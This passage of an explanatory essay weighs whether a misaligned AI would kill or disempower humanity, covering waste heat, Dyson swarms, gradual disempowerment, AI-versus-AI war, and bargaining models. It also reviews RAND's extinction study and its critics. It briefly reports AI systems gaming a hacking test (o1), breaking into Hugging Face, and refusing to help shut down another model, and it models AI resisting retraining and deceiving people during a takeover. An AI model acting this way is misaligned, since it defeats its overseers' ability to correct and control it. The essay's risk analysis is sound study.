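People could also die as a side effect of what a system builds. It might enclose the Sun, or the by-products of rapid industrial growth might ruin the climate. Christiano considers the second risk more plausible and more important.

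One of these by-products is heat. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up warming their surroundings, even if they emit no carbon dioxide. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated what this would do to a planet like Earth if its energy use kept growing. They use the formula

Δ*T* = *T* × [(1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1],

where *T* is the average surface temperature, *Q* is the waste heat and *F* is the sunlight that the planet absorbs. For Earth, *T* is 288 kelvin (K), or about 15 °C. A difference of 1 K is the same as a difference of 1 °C.

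Balbi and Lingam put humanity's energy use in 2022 at 1.8 × 10⁵ terawatt-hours, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which is 6,000 times as much. At today's level, waste heat has almost no effect on the global climate. But if energy use grew 600-fold, waste heat would equal 10% of absorbed sunlight, and the formula gives

288 × (1.1^(1/4) − 1) ≈ 7 K.

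Some people get 6 K because they start from 255 K, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates heat into space. If energy use grew by 30% a year, a 600-fold increase would take a little over 24 years.

Balbi and Lingam discuss three levels of warming. The table shows how much energy use would have to grow to reach each one, according to their formula. Energy use has grown by an average of about 2% a year since industrialisation.

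| Warming | Possible effect | Growth in energy use | Years at 30% a year | Years at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Global collapse of biodiversity | 500-fold | 24 | 315 |
| 12 K | Large areas too hot for people and other mammals | 1,050-fold | 27 | 350 |
| 42 K | Loss of much of Earth's water | 4,300-fold | 32 | 420 |

At 30% a year, the last level would come only eight years after the first, so people who had just begun to suffer badly from the heat would have very little time to stop it.

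The formula leaves out some effects that would increase the warming, such as changes in the atmosphere. It also assumes that the energy comes from fuels or nuclear reactions. Solar panels on the ground add less heat because they use sunlight that would reach Earth anyway. Covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 K and leave nowhere to grow food. A system could avoid the problem by building in space, so this danger depends on its industry growing very fast on Earth before it moves elsewhere. Nobody knows whether growth of 30% a year is realistic for an economy run by machines.

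The other danger is that the system could block Earth's sunlight with a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. As Soares points out, Earth would then freeze even if the system never touched it. By the same heat-balance calculation, a swarm that blocked 10% of Earth's sunlight would cool the planet by about 7.5 K, while the last ice age was only about 6 K colder than recent centuries. Blocking half the sunlight would lower the average temperature to about −31 °C. A swarm that doubled in size every year would go from blocking 10% of the light to all of it in a little over three years. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so it would be easy to leave a gap for it, but an indifferent system would have no reason to leave one.

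Heat would probably be a problem long before darkness. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would warm Earth by 7 K in 24 years and reach a tenth of the Sun's output in about 108 years. This supports Christiano's view that people should worry more about ordinary industry than about a Dyson swarm.

### People who can no longer pay

People could also lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

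If AI systems do all this work better and more cheaply, these reasons disappear. A company that keeps its human managers will lose business to one that replaces them. A state that wants people to make its military decisions may fear defeat by one that doesn't. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, so people can be displaced without anyone deciding that they should be. HAL could be stopped by pulling out its memory modules, but no single machine could be disconnected to stop this process.

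Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In the first, *relative disempowerment*, people live well but control a shrinking share of the economy. If the economy grew 1,000-fold while people's share of income fell from 60% to 1%, they would be about 17 times richer than before, but machines would control the other 99%.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a family has a fixed income of £30,000 a year and spends £3,000 of it on food. If demand from these businesses raises food prices by 30% a year, the same food will cost more than the family's whole income after nine years. A family living on shares that also rise by 30% a year could keep buying the same food. The outcome depends heavily on whether people own part of the growing economy and whether anyone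 still enforces their ownership.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute money to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because a government that supports everyone and doesn't need their taxes has less reason to listen to them. They compare this to *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes.

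*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax soon, before they lose their reason to look after citizens. But it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have used oil money to give their citizens fairly comfortable lives, while allowing them very little say in government. So rentier states are better evidence that people would lose power than that they would starve.

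The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a more basic objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He points out that every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario makes things worse, and that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In practice, people who are losing their livelihoods organise, and governments and companies respond. He borrows an image from a history of military technology: an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. He doesn't expect this to be peaceful, and thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict.

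This is a good objection while employers need workers and governments need soldiers, because people can refuse to cooperate. It is less convincing after that. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance and automated security forces could stop protests before they have any effect. People would therefore need to act before they lost the power to strike or refuse orders, perhaps while the economy was booming and most of them saw little reason to.

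### War between AI systems

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is a conflict between powerful AI systems. A system at war might lose everything if it delayed its expansion by a few days, whereas a system with no rivals would lose almost nothing.

Suppose two equally strong systems each double their industry every month. One of them loses three days because it keeps its power plants away from cities. From then on, it is about 7% smaller than its rival. If this reduces its chance of winning from 50% to 45%, it loses, on average, 5% of everything at stake by sparing the cities. A slight preference for keeping people alive might protect them from a lone system, but the preference would have to be far stronger to justify a loss like that.

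*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee that AI systems will make a deal to avoid such a wasteful war. Two capable agents may still fight because neither can prove that it will keep its promises, because they disagree about what is fair, or because one misjudges the other's strength. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions the theory that Germany's fear of a rising Russia helped to cause the First World War. AI agents may find trust even harder, since they can deceive one another and their owners can easily create or delete them. Binding commitments could help, but each side might also race to commit to a tough position first.

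Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks one system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Christiano's argument depends on at least two systems having similar strength, so it is much weaker if Soares is right. Peace between AI systems wouldn't necessarily help people, though. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that several AI systems could agree to divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another compared AI systems to the European colonial powers, which constantly fought each other and still conquered much of the world.

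### From mass death to extinction

Most of these routes could kill a very large number of people without killing everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that extinction needs a separate explanation, because people live in many places and some may adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. The table shows what each route assumes and how it would probably end if nothing else happened.

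| Route | The system's goals | The power it needs | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter and energy | Large goals that more resources always help | Enough to take land from everyone | Extinction if it uses the whole planet, otherwise mass death |
| Threat | Any goal that people could obstruct | Enough to defeat people, but not enough to feel safe | Disempowerment or mass death; extinction if it considers every survivor dangerous |
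| Heat | Fast growth on Earth | Control of most industry | Mass death at first; probably extinction if growth continues |
| Darkness | Growth across the solar system | The ability to build on a vast scale in space | Extinction, unless survivors have their own source of energy |
| Economic displacement | Ordinary commercial or political goals | Many systems that together do nearly all the work | Disempowerment; mass death if people can't afford food |
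| War between systems | Goals that conflict with those of a rival | Two or more systems of similar strength | Mass death; extinction if the fighting makes Earth uninhabitable |

Even an AI that saw people as a threat may have little reason to hunt down every survivor, because villagers on a remote island without electricity or computer chips would be very unlikely to build a rival AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which an AI kills people because it finds "the remaining humans too much of an impediment". This could mean that they are dangerous or simply that they are in the way.

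Experts disagree about how likely people would be to survive losing power to AI. The same report quotes the philosopher Leonard Dung, who thinks extinction is the most likely form of permanent disempowerment by AI. Kulveit and colleagues say only that gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction. One reason to take Dung's view seriously is that one route to extinction can follow another. People who had lost control of the economy could do little to stop it from overheating the planet, and the survivors of a war between AI systems would have to live with whatever the winner built next.

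## Whether abundant resources would lead it to leave people alone

A system that wanted land, energy or matter could take them from the places where people live. Many sceptics think it wouldn't bother, because there is far more of all three elsewhere.

### The case from abundance

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, made this argument at a conference in June 2017. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said AI systems would realise that space holds far more resources than Earth's "thin film of biosphere". Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth. He expects AI systems to travel by radio at the speed of light and to cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. People couldn't follow them and would no longer be the most important beings, but nothing in his account requires the AI systems to kill them.

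The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Two sides have a reason to fight over resources only if they want the same scarce thing and it is worth more than they would lose by fighting. Two men might fight over a bottle of water in a desert, but not beside a lake. Machines are also much better suited to space than people are, since they need no air and can collect sunlight there around the clock. A system that could get the energy it needs with 3 units of effort in space, or with 1 unit on Earth plus 8 for a war, would go to space.

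In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) explains why he isn't very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, he suggests developing space faster so that people and AI systems compete less for scarce resources. He points out that Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos are already trying to put data centers there. This could make it easier for an AI that would be harmed by a war to leave people alone, because fighting over Earth becomes less attractive as going to space gets cheaper.

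In an earlier interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber himself gave a reason to doubt that there will be enough for everyone. He predicted that many users would give AI systems different goals that often partly conflicted with human ones, and that the availability of physical resources would help decide which systems became dominant. If he is right, AI systems will compete for resources however abundant those are, and each will have a reason to take Earth's as well.

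### What sparing people would cost

Yudkowsky accepts that Earth's share of the Sun's light is minute. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a reply to the abundance argument from 2024, puts it at 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰. He got this figure from an AI model, but it is easy to check. Imagine a sphere around the Sun that is just large enough to reach Earth. All of the Sun's light passes through it, and Earth blocks a disc as wide as the planet. If *R* is Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, both in metres, the fraction it blocks is

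π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.37 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. A system with a Dyson swarm would lose this share of its energy if it left a gap for Earth.

The argument that abundant resources would lead an AI to leave people alone is strongest for sunlight, because Earth has a much larger share of the planets' matter than of the Sun's light. Earth has about 1/450 of the mass of all the planets and about half the mass of the four rocky ones. The asteroid belt, which people often suggest mining instead, has only about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass. A system that wanted rock and metal would therefore give up a much larger share of what it wanted by leaving Earth alone than one that wanted sunlight, at least until it reached other stars.

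How much a system would lose by sparing people also depends on timing. A system that has just taken over controls nothing beyond Earth, so it can't yet use resources in space. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano treats the loss mainly as a delay, and guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow a system's expansion by something more like a month than a year. He estimates that killing people would gain it between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources.

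A rough calculation supports this range. Because the universe is expanding, a fleet that left today at nearly the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16 billion light-years. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the reachable volume shrinks by about

3 / 16,000,000,000,

or one part in 5 billion. A month's delay would cost about one part in 64 billion.

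This assumes a very patient system. A system that valued next year's results 10% less than this year's would count a month's delay as a loss of nearly 1%, about 500 million times the patient system's loss. Christiano lists such impatience among the reasons an AI system might kill people. A war with a rival would also make delay much more harmful to the system.

### Why a low price isn't enough

Yudkowsky's main objection is about motive. He compares the system to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. If Arnault has $170 billion, a share of his fortune equal to Earth's share of the sunlight is

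$170,000,000,000 × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ $77.18.

Arnault can easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he won't do it just because he can. He might spend that much on a very expensive cookie if he wanted one. Similarly, a gap in the swarm would leave the system slightly worse off. Abundant resources would make that loss relatively small, but if the system cared about nothing on Earth, it would have no reason to accept even a small loss.

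Arnault and his company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire. Yudkowsky replies that his comparison allows for Arnault doing some good. If Arnault gave $77 each to random causes until he ran out of money, he could make about 2.2 billion gifts, but there are far more possible causes than that. Any particular cause would probably get nothing unless he had a reason to choose it.

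A better objection is that people would be asking to keep something they already have. Suppose Arnault takes over a small firm that earned its owner $77 a year, and the owner asks him to keep paying the $77. Many people would expect him to agree, because they think a decent man would feel that the owner had some claim on him. A machine might not recognise such a claim, so this comparison also depends on what the system values.

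Yudkowsky adds that if a system did care about people, it wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Even if crops turn only 1% of the light they receive into food, feeding everyone takes less than a thousandth of that sunlight. He concludes that the size of the solar system hardly matters to the argument.

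That is right for a system that cares about people a lot or not at all. For a system that cares very slightly, the outcome could depend on the size of the solar system. A system willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people would spare them if that took a billionth, but not if it took a thousandth.

A system could also use resources from both Earth and space. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a system to people, who have plenty of land but still destroy the forests where chimpanzees live because they want that land and wood too. Few people have anything against chimpanzees, and some work hard to protect them.

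The system that went to space to avoid a war later faces the same choice about Earth. If taking Earth's energy still requires 1 unit plus 8 for the war, the system will stay away unless the energy is worth more than 9. But if it has grown so strong that the war would require only 0.1, it will attack for anything worth more than 1.1. The energy available in space is the same in both cases, so people are safe in the first only because fighting them would still require so much.

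### A system that has had enough

Smith also makes an argument that doesn't depend on how much there is in space. Economists usually assume that people always want a little more of something. He argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could give itself a *bliss point*, a state in which nothing more would make it better off. It would then have no use for infinite water, energy or land. He suggests deliberately giving fairly smart AI this ability, so that it could turn itself into "a harmless stoner". He notes that consumption of goods has levelled off as societies have grown richer and shifted their spending towards services, which he takes as a sign that people are already moving this way.

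The comparison with people is weak, because world energy use is still growing. Many systems would also avoid rewriting their goals. Omohundro's chess robot would resist any change that led it to play less chess, so it would not make itself content to be idle. Smith's idea works better for a system whose goal is its own satisfaction, which it could reach by changing itself. But it might then want to protect that satisfaction forever from people, who could still switch it off.

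Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most systems would never be fully satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but once she can breathe, she doesn't hoard oxygen. Her wish to make the world better has no such limit, though, so neither do her wishes as a whole. Likewise, an AI with many goals would never be fully satisfied if more resources always helped with even one of them. If it had 20 goals, each with an independent 90% chance of having a limit, the chance that all of them did would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

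Even a modest goal can use up resources. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is for a particular car to be red. It could use ever more energy to check the color and build defenses against anyone who might paint the car blue.

However, this extra effort soon achieves very little. If the system is already certain to within one part in a billion that the car will stay red, all the resources in the universe can raise its certainty by at most that billionth. Almost any other consideration would outweigh so small a gain, including a weak preference for leaving people alone. A system whose goal is almost fully met is therefore less dangerous than one that tries to make as many paperclips as possible, even if neither ever has enough resources.

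Yudkowsky also doubts that companies would be content with an easygoing system. He says that if OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard this as a failure and build another. He expects training on harder problems to produce more persistent systems. In a 2024 hacking test, the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 started it with a command that printed the answer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face this July went much further.

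A system can be persistent without wanting unlimited resources. Yudkowsky gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn, but only within the game. It has never tried to get more chessboards. Developers have a strong commercial reason to build systems that work hard on a task, but those systems won't necessarily want the whole Sun. Yudkowsky answers that even a lazy system might build a hard-working one to save itself trouble.

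### Trade with a stronger partner

People might not need the system's goodwill if they had something to sell it. According to the law of comparative advantage, trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
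| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both goods faster, but its lead is greater in buns. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it needs to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it needs for one. Both countries therefore benefit from any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. Suppose the price is two buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries end up with 30 of each, and Freedonia saves one hour of work while Sylvania saves five.

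But the law compares trade only with not trading, and a much stronger partner may also have the option of conquest. Suppose that Freedonia could seize Sylvania's farmland, and that the extra land would cut its work to 20 hours, including its share of the work of fighting the war. Conquest would save it six hours, while trade would save it only one. Yudkowsky mentions Native Americans, whose labor wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. Europeans traded with them for furs for generations and still took most of the land.

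The law also doesn't guarantee the weaker side a living. Suppose a machine can do a woman's whole day's work in one minute, and an extra minute of machine time costs 2p. Nobody will pay her more than 2p a day. If her food costs £3 a day, she could trade to everyone's advantage and still starve. Horses were in much the same position once there were cars, because their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay.

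Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more hopeful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that AI labour could become so valuable that AI systems would lose money by doing minor jobs themselves, and would pay people to do them. If the machine in the example could earn £50 in that minute by doing something else, it could pay the woman up to £50 for her day's work and be no worse off.

Which of these cases is realistic depends on how easily machines can be added. While computer chips and power stations are scarce, machine time may be worth far more than it costs to run, and people could earn good wages. Once a system can build another machine cheaply, it has no reason to pay a person more than that machine would cost. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would get $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, he has reason to pay that much only if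 he can't buy one for less elsewhere.

To trade for Earth's sunlight, people would also have to use it to make something worth more to the system than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Unlike horses, people can own property, go to court and fight back, but these advantages help only while the system respects property or has reason to avoid a fight.

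### Bargaining instead of fighting

Even an AI system that could win a war might prefer a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the *bargaining model* of war, which starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose people and an AI system dispute something worth 100. The system has an 80% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. The system can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and people can expect 20 − 10 = 10. Any deal that gives the system between 70 and 90 leaves both sides better off than a war.

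Such a deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If people think they have a 50% chance, they expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war and won't accept less, while the system won't accept less than 70. The two demands add up to 110, but there is only 100 to divide. Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides analyse information differently.

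He also expects trouble with commitments. A system that gets stronger every month may honestly accept 70 today but demand 95 next year, when it could win that much by force. People who foresee this may fight while they still have a chance.

Salib and Goldstein model the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides end up worse off when each makes the choice that is best for itself. Under current law, AI systems are the property of companies. These companies would want to switch off or retrain a misaligned system, and the system would have reason to stop them. The table shows what each side gets in the model, where only the order of the numbers matters.

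| | AI doesn't attack | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People don't attack | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

If people don't attack, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If people do attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for it in both cases, and the same is true for people, so each side attacks and gets 1,000, even though each would get 3,000 if both kept the peace.

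Their solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A single peace treaty wouldn't work, because if either side broke it, the other would not survive to sue. Instead they imagine billions of ordinary deals, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal would make both sides a little richer, and an attack would end all future deals.

Suppose future trade is worth an extra 5,000 to each side. Peace then brings 8,000, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings 5,000, so a side that expects peace does best to keep it. A side that is certain of an attack should still attack first, since that brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Keeping the peace is the better choice here as long as the chance of an attack by the other side is below 75%. Trade therefore makes peace possible but not certain, and a serious scare could still start a war.

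Very few models of this kind exist. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Salib and Goldstein's work a notable exception to an almost complete lack of formal analysis. Salib and Goldstein say that other games could fit the situation and that they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Their argument is also meant for systems of roughly human ability, for which an all-out war would be risky. They accept that a system strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them. The two hopes, trade and abundant resources, may therefore not hold at the same time. Trade protects people best while AI systems are still weak, but at that stage there is little beyond Earth to divide. By the time a system has the resources of space, it may no longer need human partners.

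Very powerful systems might still avoid a war if sparing people took few enough resources. If an attack had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in the system's destruction, its expected loss would be a billionth of everything it had, about twice what it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. But sparing people is also risky, since they might build a rival. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could all but rule out serious trouble from people using less than a trillionth of its resources. With so little energy at stake, the system's choice depends mostly on whether it is safer to attack people or to guard them.

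In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, a Noahpinion post from early this year, Smith argues that an AI able to control the physical world would choose peace because it would understand that coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide. His evidence is that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. Yet in the same post he compares a robot takeover to European settlers' treatment of Native Americans, and the settlers came from the richer and more technologically advanced societies. Rich countries today mostly keep the peace with neighbours who could hurt them or who buy their goods, which is weak evidence of how they would treat people who could do neither. Smith also says he has become much more worried about catastrophic risk from AI, though mainly because terrorists could use it to design viruses.

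### Caring a little

Christiano replies to Soares that if killing people gains a system no more than a billionth of its resources, even a minute preference for keeping them alive outweighs the gain. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks AI preferences will probably be messy too, and that there are many ways a system might come to care slightly about the civilization that created it.

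A small preference can also work against people. A system might slightly dislike them, or might want to build a giant data center on Earth in particular. Christiano considers both possibilities more likely than a system that doesn't care about people at all and kills them only for their resources. On his view, whether a powerful system with no rivals would leave people alone depends on its small preferences, and hardly at all on how much energy it could get from Earth.

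Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem, which is getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. His reasoning is easier to follow if we separate what the AI cares about from how much it cares. Getting it to care about the right thing may be the hard part, and that must be done just as accurately whether the AI devotes a billionth of its resources to that thing or half of them.

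He also considers it plausible that a system would care slightly about something similar to people, but he expects it to satisfy that preference with an improved copy and get rid of the originals. People who set out to preserve nature might likewise end up changing it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering. Similarly, people who liked having wolves around bred them to suit themselves, eventually producing dogs as different from wolves as the pug.

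A well-meant preference for happy minds could still count against people. Suppose that a system would spend a millionth of its resources on happy minds, which is over 2,000 times what it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. If it could use Earth's share to run a trillion simple, happy programs, it might still prefer them to eight billion people who are often miserable.

Training sometimes gives AI systems attitudes that nobody specifically intended. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal to help shut down another model may be an example, and it gives some support to Christiano's view that a system might come to care slightly about others. The evidence is weak because Soares's claim is about what a system would value after it had become far more capable and had thought its values through, which nobody can yet test.

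A system could also have selfish reasons to keep people. Carl Shulman, who wrote the 2010 paper on indifference with Yudkowsky, raises the possibility that people would be useful for trade or science, or that the system might worry about how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. Soares grants that a system might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and doesn't claim to be confident that nobody ends up in an alien zoo. Such reasons would be far too weak to protect people if sparing them took a large share of the system's resources, but they might be enough if it took only a billionth.

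Shulman also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares present the danger. He argues that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If people might well survive with a small share of the resources, it is misleading to tell them that they will almost certainly die. Soares agrees that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means that it will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology. But he thinks that outcome is unlikely, and he says his post was only about a system that doesn't care at all.

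## Whether it could kill everyone, by intent or by accident

A system with a reason to kill everyone would still need a way to do it. People often disagree about whether it could because some are thinking of a catastrophe and others of extinction.

### From catastrophe to extinction

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who studied global catastrophic risk under a 2022 US law, distinguish events that seriously set back civilisation worldwide from events that kill everyone. The gap between the two is very large. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people would leave 820,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led RAND's study of extinction from AI, gives a similar example in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity to leave only 5,000 people.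 If those 5,000 increased by 1% a year, the population would return to 8.2 billion in about 1,400 years.

Extinction depends heavily on whether a disaster reaches every place where people live, not just on how many people survive. If a disease killed 99.99% of people at random, a town of 50,000 would have about five survivors, who might struggle to feed themselves or find anyone else. An island community that never caught the disease would have a much better chance of lasting.

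A series of disasters could also kill everyone, even if no single one could. If three disasters each killed 99% of the people still alive, 8.2 billion would fall to 8,200, and a fourth would leave 82. In practice more would survive, because a remote valley that protects people from one disaster often protects them from the next. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND researchers thought a capable attacker might well combine methods. They also warned that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to natural catastrophes. If a small population had a 5% chance of dying out in each century, its chance of dying out within 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

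### What RAND found

RAND published the study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Vermeer worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate.

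| Threat | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Too few weapons to reach everyone |
| Engineered disease | Possible, but of unknown likelihood | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Hiding production on an enormous scale |

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The researchers concluded that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. A nuclear war could still kill a very large number of people.

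The team was less sure about disease. Vermeer calls it a plausible extinction threat, while the report concludes only that the team could not rule it out. A disease might kill nearly everyone it reached, but people would hide from it, and an AI would have to find them and kill them some other way.

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and it would take less of them to make the whole planet uninhabitable than the mass of plastic people produce each year. The team called this a potential refutation of its own hypothesis, which sceptics who cite the study as reassurance tend not to mention.

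In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and the ability to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Today's systems lack the last, because they still depend on people to keep running.

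### What RAND could have missed

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that RAND's researchers tried to predict what a far cleverer mind would do, and gave no reason why it would keep to the three methods they studied. A military planner in 1900 who tried to list every way to destroy a city in a day would have missed the atomic bomb, and a superintelligence might be further ahead of RAND's researchers than the weapon builders of 1945 were of that planner.

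One commenter answered that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should name a method RAND had overlooked. Some limits apply even to an opponent whose moves nobody can predict. A chess player can't foresee Stockfish's next move but knows that it can't checkmate anyone with only a king. Similarly, any method of killing everyone takes energy and materials and has to reach people in remote places. But nobody knows the limits of technology as completely as the rules of chess, so the commenter's argument rules out some unknown methods but not all of them.

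The objection therefore weakens RAND's conclusion that extinction would be very hard, because to know that, the researchers would have to know that there was no easier method. It doesn't weaken the conclusion that extinction is possible, which requires only one method that would work.

The Observatory also objects that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI could similarly take control with few deaths. It could then kill the survivors by any method and over any length of time, for instance by making some people kill others.

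The German occupation of the Netherlands supports this. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, far more people than had died in the conquest. Allied armies ended the occupation after five years, but an AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies.

The commenter complained that this changes the subject, since RAND had chosen to study ways of killing everyone, not ways of taking power. That is true, but it also shows how much RAND's answer depends on people still being able to fight back. The takeover would be the hard part for an AI, because afterward it would no longer need to hide what it was doing.

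### Whether it could happen by accident

Vermeer says none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. He does think developers might unintentionally build an AI that meets all four requirements, but that AI would still be trying to kill everyone.

His conclusion is easier to assess if we ask separately whether each kind of disaster could start without anyone intending extinction, and whether it could then kill everyone.

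| Disaster | Could it start without that intention? | Could it kill everyone without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes, for example after a false alarm | Probably not, because some people would survive |
| Disease | Yes | Probably not, because isolated communities would survive |
| Powerful greenhouse gases while people are in charge | Not on the scale required | No, because people would have time to stop it |
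| Waste heat or loss of sunlight after a takeover | Yes | Yes, if nobody could stop it |
| People priced out of food and land | Yes | Perhaps, if machines eventually used all the land |

In the first two cases, killing everyone would mean hunting down survivors who no longer threatened the AI.

RAND's argument about greenhouse gases is different because it assumes people could still stop the AI. The researchers thought the AI would need to intend extinction because it would have to hide the production from them. After a takeover, it would have nobody to hide from. The same gases could then be a by-product of its industry, like the waste heat in the table, and it would not have to hunt for survivors because the whole planet would become unlivable. So "inadvertently" is a fair description of what could happen after a takeover, but not of what an AI could do while people still run the world.

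Time matters for the same reason. Suppose a side effect would take 30 years to kill everyone, and people have a 10% chance of stopping it in any given year. The chance that nobody stops it in time is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If a takeover has reduced their chance of stopping it to 0.1% a year, the chance that nobody does rises to 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. The 4% figure is probably too low, because people who have failed to act for ten years may never act. Even so, a slow side effect is dangerous mainly when people have lost the power to respond.

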